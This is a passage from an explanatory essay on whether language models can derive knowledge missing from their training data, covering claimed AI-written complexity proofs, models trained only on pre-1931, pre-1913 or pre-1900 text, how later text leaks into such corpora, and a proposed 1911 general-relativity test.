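For an n × n table, both formulas have n! terms, and only the signs differ. Clever methods calculate the determinant in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. The best known method for the permanent needs about 2ⁿ. Valiant conjectured that no sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only like a power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that the number must be at least

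2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0

Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k · log n), with logarithms to base 2. The exponent in Anthropic's bound is larger once (log n)^(1/3) exceeds k/c, which happens for every k when n is large enough. If c were 1, the bound would exceed n³ once n passed 2²⁷, or about 134 million. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude discovered the result and wrote the 70-page paper, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. The model also wrote about 73,000 lines of code that let the program Lean check the proof.

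No training document can have contained this proof, because nobody had found one. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of a known technique. The proof settles one case with an argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book. The model had presumably read about all of these methods many times. Its own contribution was to combine them and add a compression step that Aaronson describes as highly nontrivial.

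A day later, OpenAI published an AI-written proof about how quickly two n × n tables of numbers can be multiplied. This takes about n^ω steps, and the smallest possible value of ω had been unknown since the late 1960s. Many experts believed it was 2, and Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident of this. The proof shows that it is 9/4. GPT-3.5 had guessed Istanbul, the popular answer, when the evidence pointed to Ankara, but a model that can construct a proof need not be misled in this way.

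A strong model can therefore derive results that are absent from its training data. Deleting the proof of a textbook theorem should be even less of an obstacle, since most textbook theorems are much easier to prove than a conjecture that stayed open for 47 years. But these models had the whole literature on the subject. If a filter removed all of algebraic complexity theory, a model would have to reinvent the definitions and techniques before it could attempt a proof, and nobody has tested whether a model can do that.

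None of this applies to experimental facts. The remaining documents may not determine the answer, as with the shipwreck, and there is no equivalent of Lean to check guesses. A model can make thousands of attempts at a proof and discard every one that fails the check, but it needs a laboratory to find out which temperature makes a reaction work. If a filter removes mostly facts of this kind, better reasoning alone will not recover them, although it may narrow down the experiments worth trying.

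### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can test what a model can work out without later observations by training it only on text written before a certain date, which removes everything learned afterwards. Instructing a modern model to pretend it lacks that knowledge is a poor substitute. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that such an instruction still leaves a gap of 52% between the model and one that never had the knowledge.

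Several groups have built such models, at first mainly to test economic forecasts using models with no data from the period being forecast. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists ChronoGPT, a 2025 series with a model for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, a 2025 family of four-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The largest in a 2026 comparison is Talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

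Researchers tested whether models trained on old text, with no knowledge of digital computers, could learn to program from examples in their prompts. Each model saw a few short Python programs and had 100 attempts at every problem in a standard test. The models solved some of the problems, and larger ones did slightly better. But every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the example programs. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

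Allowing 100 attempts makes a weak ability look stronger, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Even so, models with the same design trained on web text, which includes a lot of code, did far better. A few examples in a prompt replaced very little of what the models would have learned from the missing documents.

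Some of the difference may come from the quality of the old text. Levine and colleagues also compared Talkie with a twin trained on web pages using the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average across standard tests, and removing questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have answered closed only about half the gap. The software that converts scans of old books into text makes many mistakes. In their experiments, models trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, or 70% after simple cleaning. So besides lacking computer science, Talkie is a weaker model than its size suggests.

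When the missing knowledge is a fact about the world after a model's training texts were written, the model may invent an answer. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a model trained on Classical Chinese with questions about modern inventions. The model explained the internet in terms of manufacturing quotas, using the language of Qing dynasty officials, and Bitcoin in terms of the rules for ritual jade. These answers were grammatically flawless but wrong, and the model could not have reached the right ones by reasoning about Qing administration.

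### How later text gets in

These models are also a severe test of filtering, because a single modern footnote can reveal later events. An early version of Talkie with seven billion parameters could state that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and name some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also describe some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a classifier that looks for anachronistic phrases. They say modern text can still get through in documents with the wrong date and in old books with a later introduction or notes. Newer scanning software based on language models makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

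In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report that their model, TypewriterLM, produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to particular volumes in the training data. Library records can date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 had passed the date filter.

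They also measured leakage in several models by asking about 1,744 historical events. An answer met the strict standard if it gave the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail. The table gives both scores for versions fine-tuned to answer questions.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict / relaxed | Later events, strict / relaxed |
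|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The leakage looks tiny, but the models also knew little about the events they were supposed to know. The relaxed score for later events divided by the relaxed score for earlier events, a rough counterpart of R, is about 0.02 for Talkie and 0.03 for TypewriterLM. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses from the wording of the question. The standard GPT-1900 base includes some text from after 1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so GPT-1900's low score doesn't show that its data were clean.

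Another common check measures how hard it is for a model to predict descriptions of events. Talkie does worse on events after 1930, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tested a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found that descriptions of later events were also harder to predict for models without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text.

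Fine-tuning is a second way for deleted knowledge to get back into a model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) counts an item as leaked if it appears in either the pretraining text or the instruction data, so both have to be clean. To keep their instruction data clean, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues allowed only answers built from words in a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers, and they concede that this inevitably made Talkie's behaviour more modern. After this training, the seven-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those in a web article.

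### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

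General relativity can't be measured directly, and its equations don't follow from what physicists knew in 1911, because other theories of gravity also fitted most of the data. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models therefore couldn't have discovered it. He grants that a modern model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But finding those assumptions takes abduction, which he thinks language models are structurally incapable of when data are as scarce as they were for Einstein.

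The proofs of November 2026 don't settle this, because they start from agreed definitions and prove a statement that somebody else had conjectured. But finding a long proof also requires inventing intermediate ideas, so "structurally incapable" is a risky claim. A model limited to what was known in 1911 would also have one way to check its work. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

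The model would be unable to make other checks. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun bends starlight by about half the amount his finished theory gives. A model might derive the larger figure, but it would need the eclipse measurements of 1919 to know which was right.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* tests an easier version. It is GPT-1900 trained with reinforcement learning to explain why 19th-century physics fails on observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model is given the observations, so it has to produce only the reasoning. But whoever designs the rewards knows the modern explanation, so the rewards can contain hints. The model card lists a base model trained on 22 billion tokens, apparently the one whose training data includes text from after 1900.

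The full test needs a strong model trained on no text from after the cutoff, and nobody seems to have one yet. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues warn that keeping later text out will probably get harder as these models grow. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text. Talkie and TypewriterLM also trained mainly on English, while much of the physics Einstein built on was in German. If such a model failed, we would learn little about what stronger ones could do, and we would learn nothing from a success if even one later textbook had slipped into the corpus.
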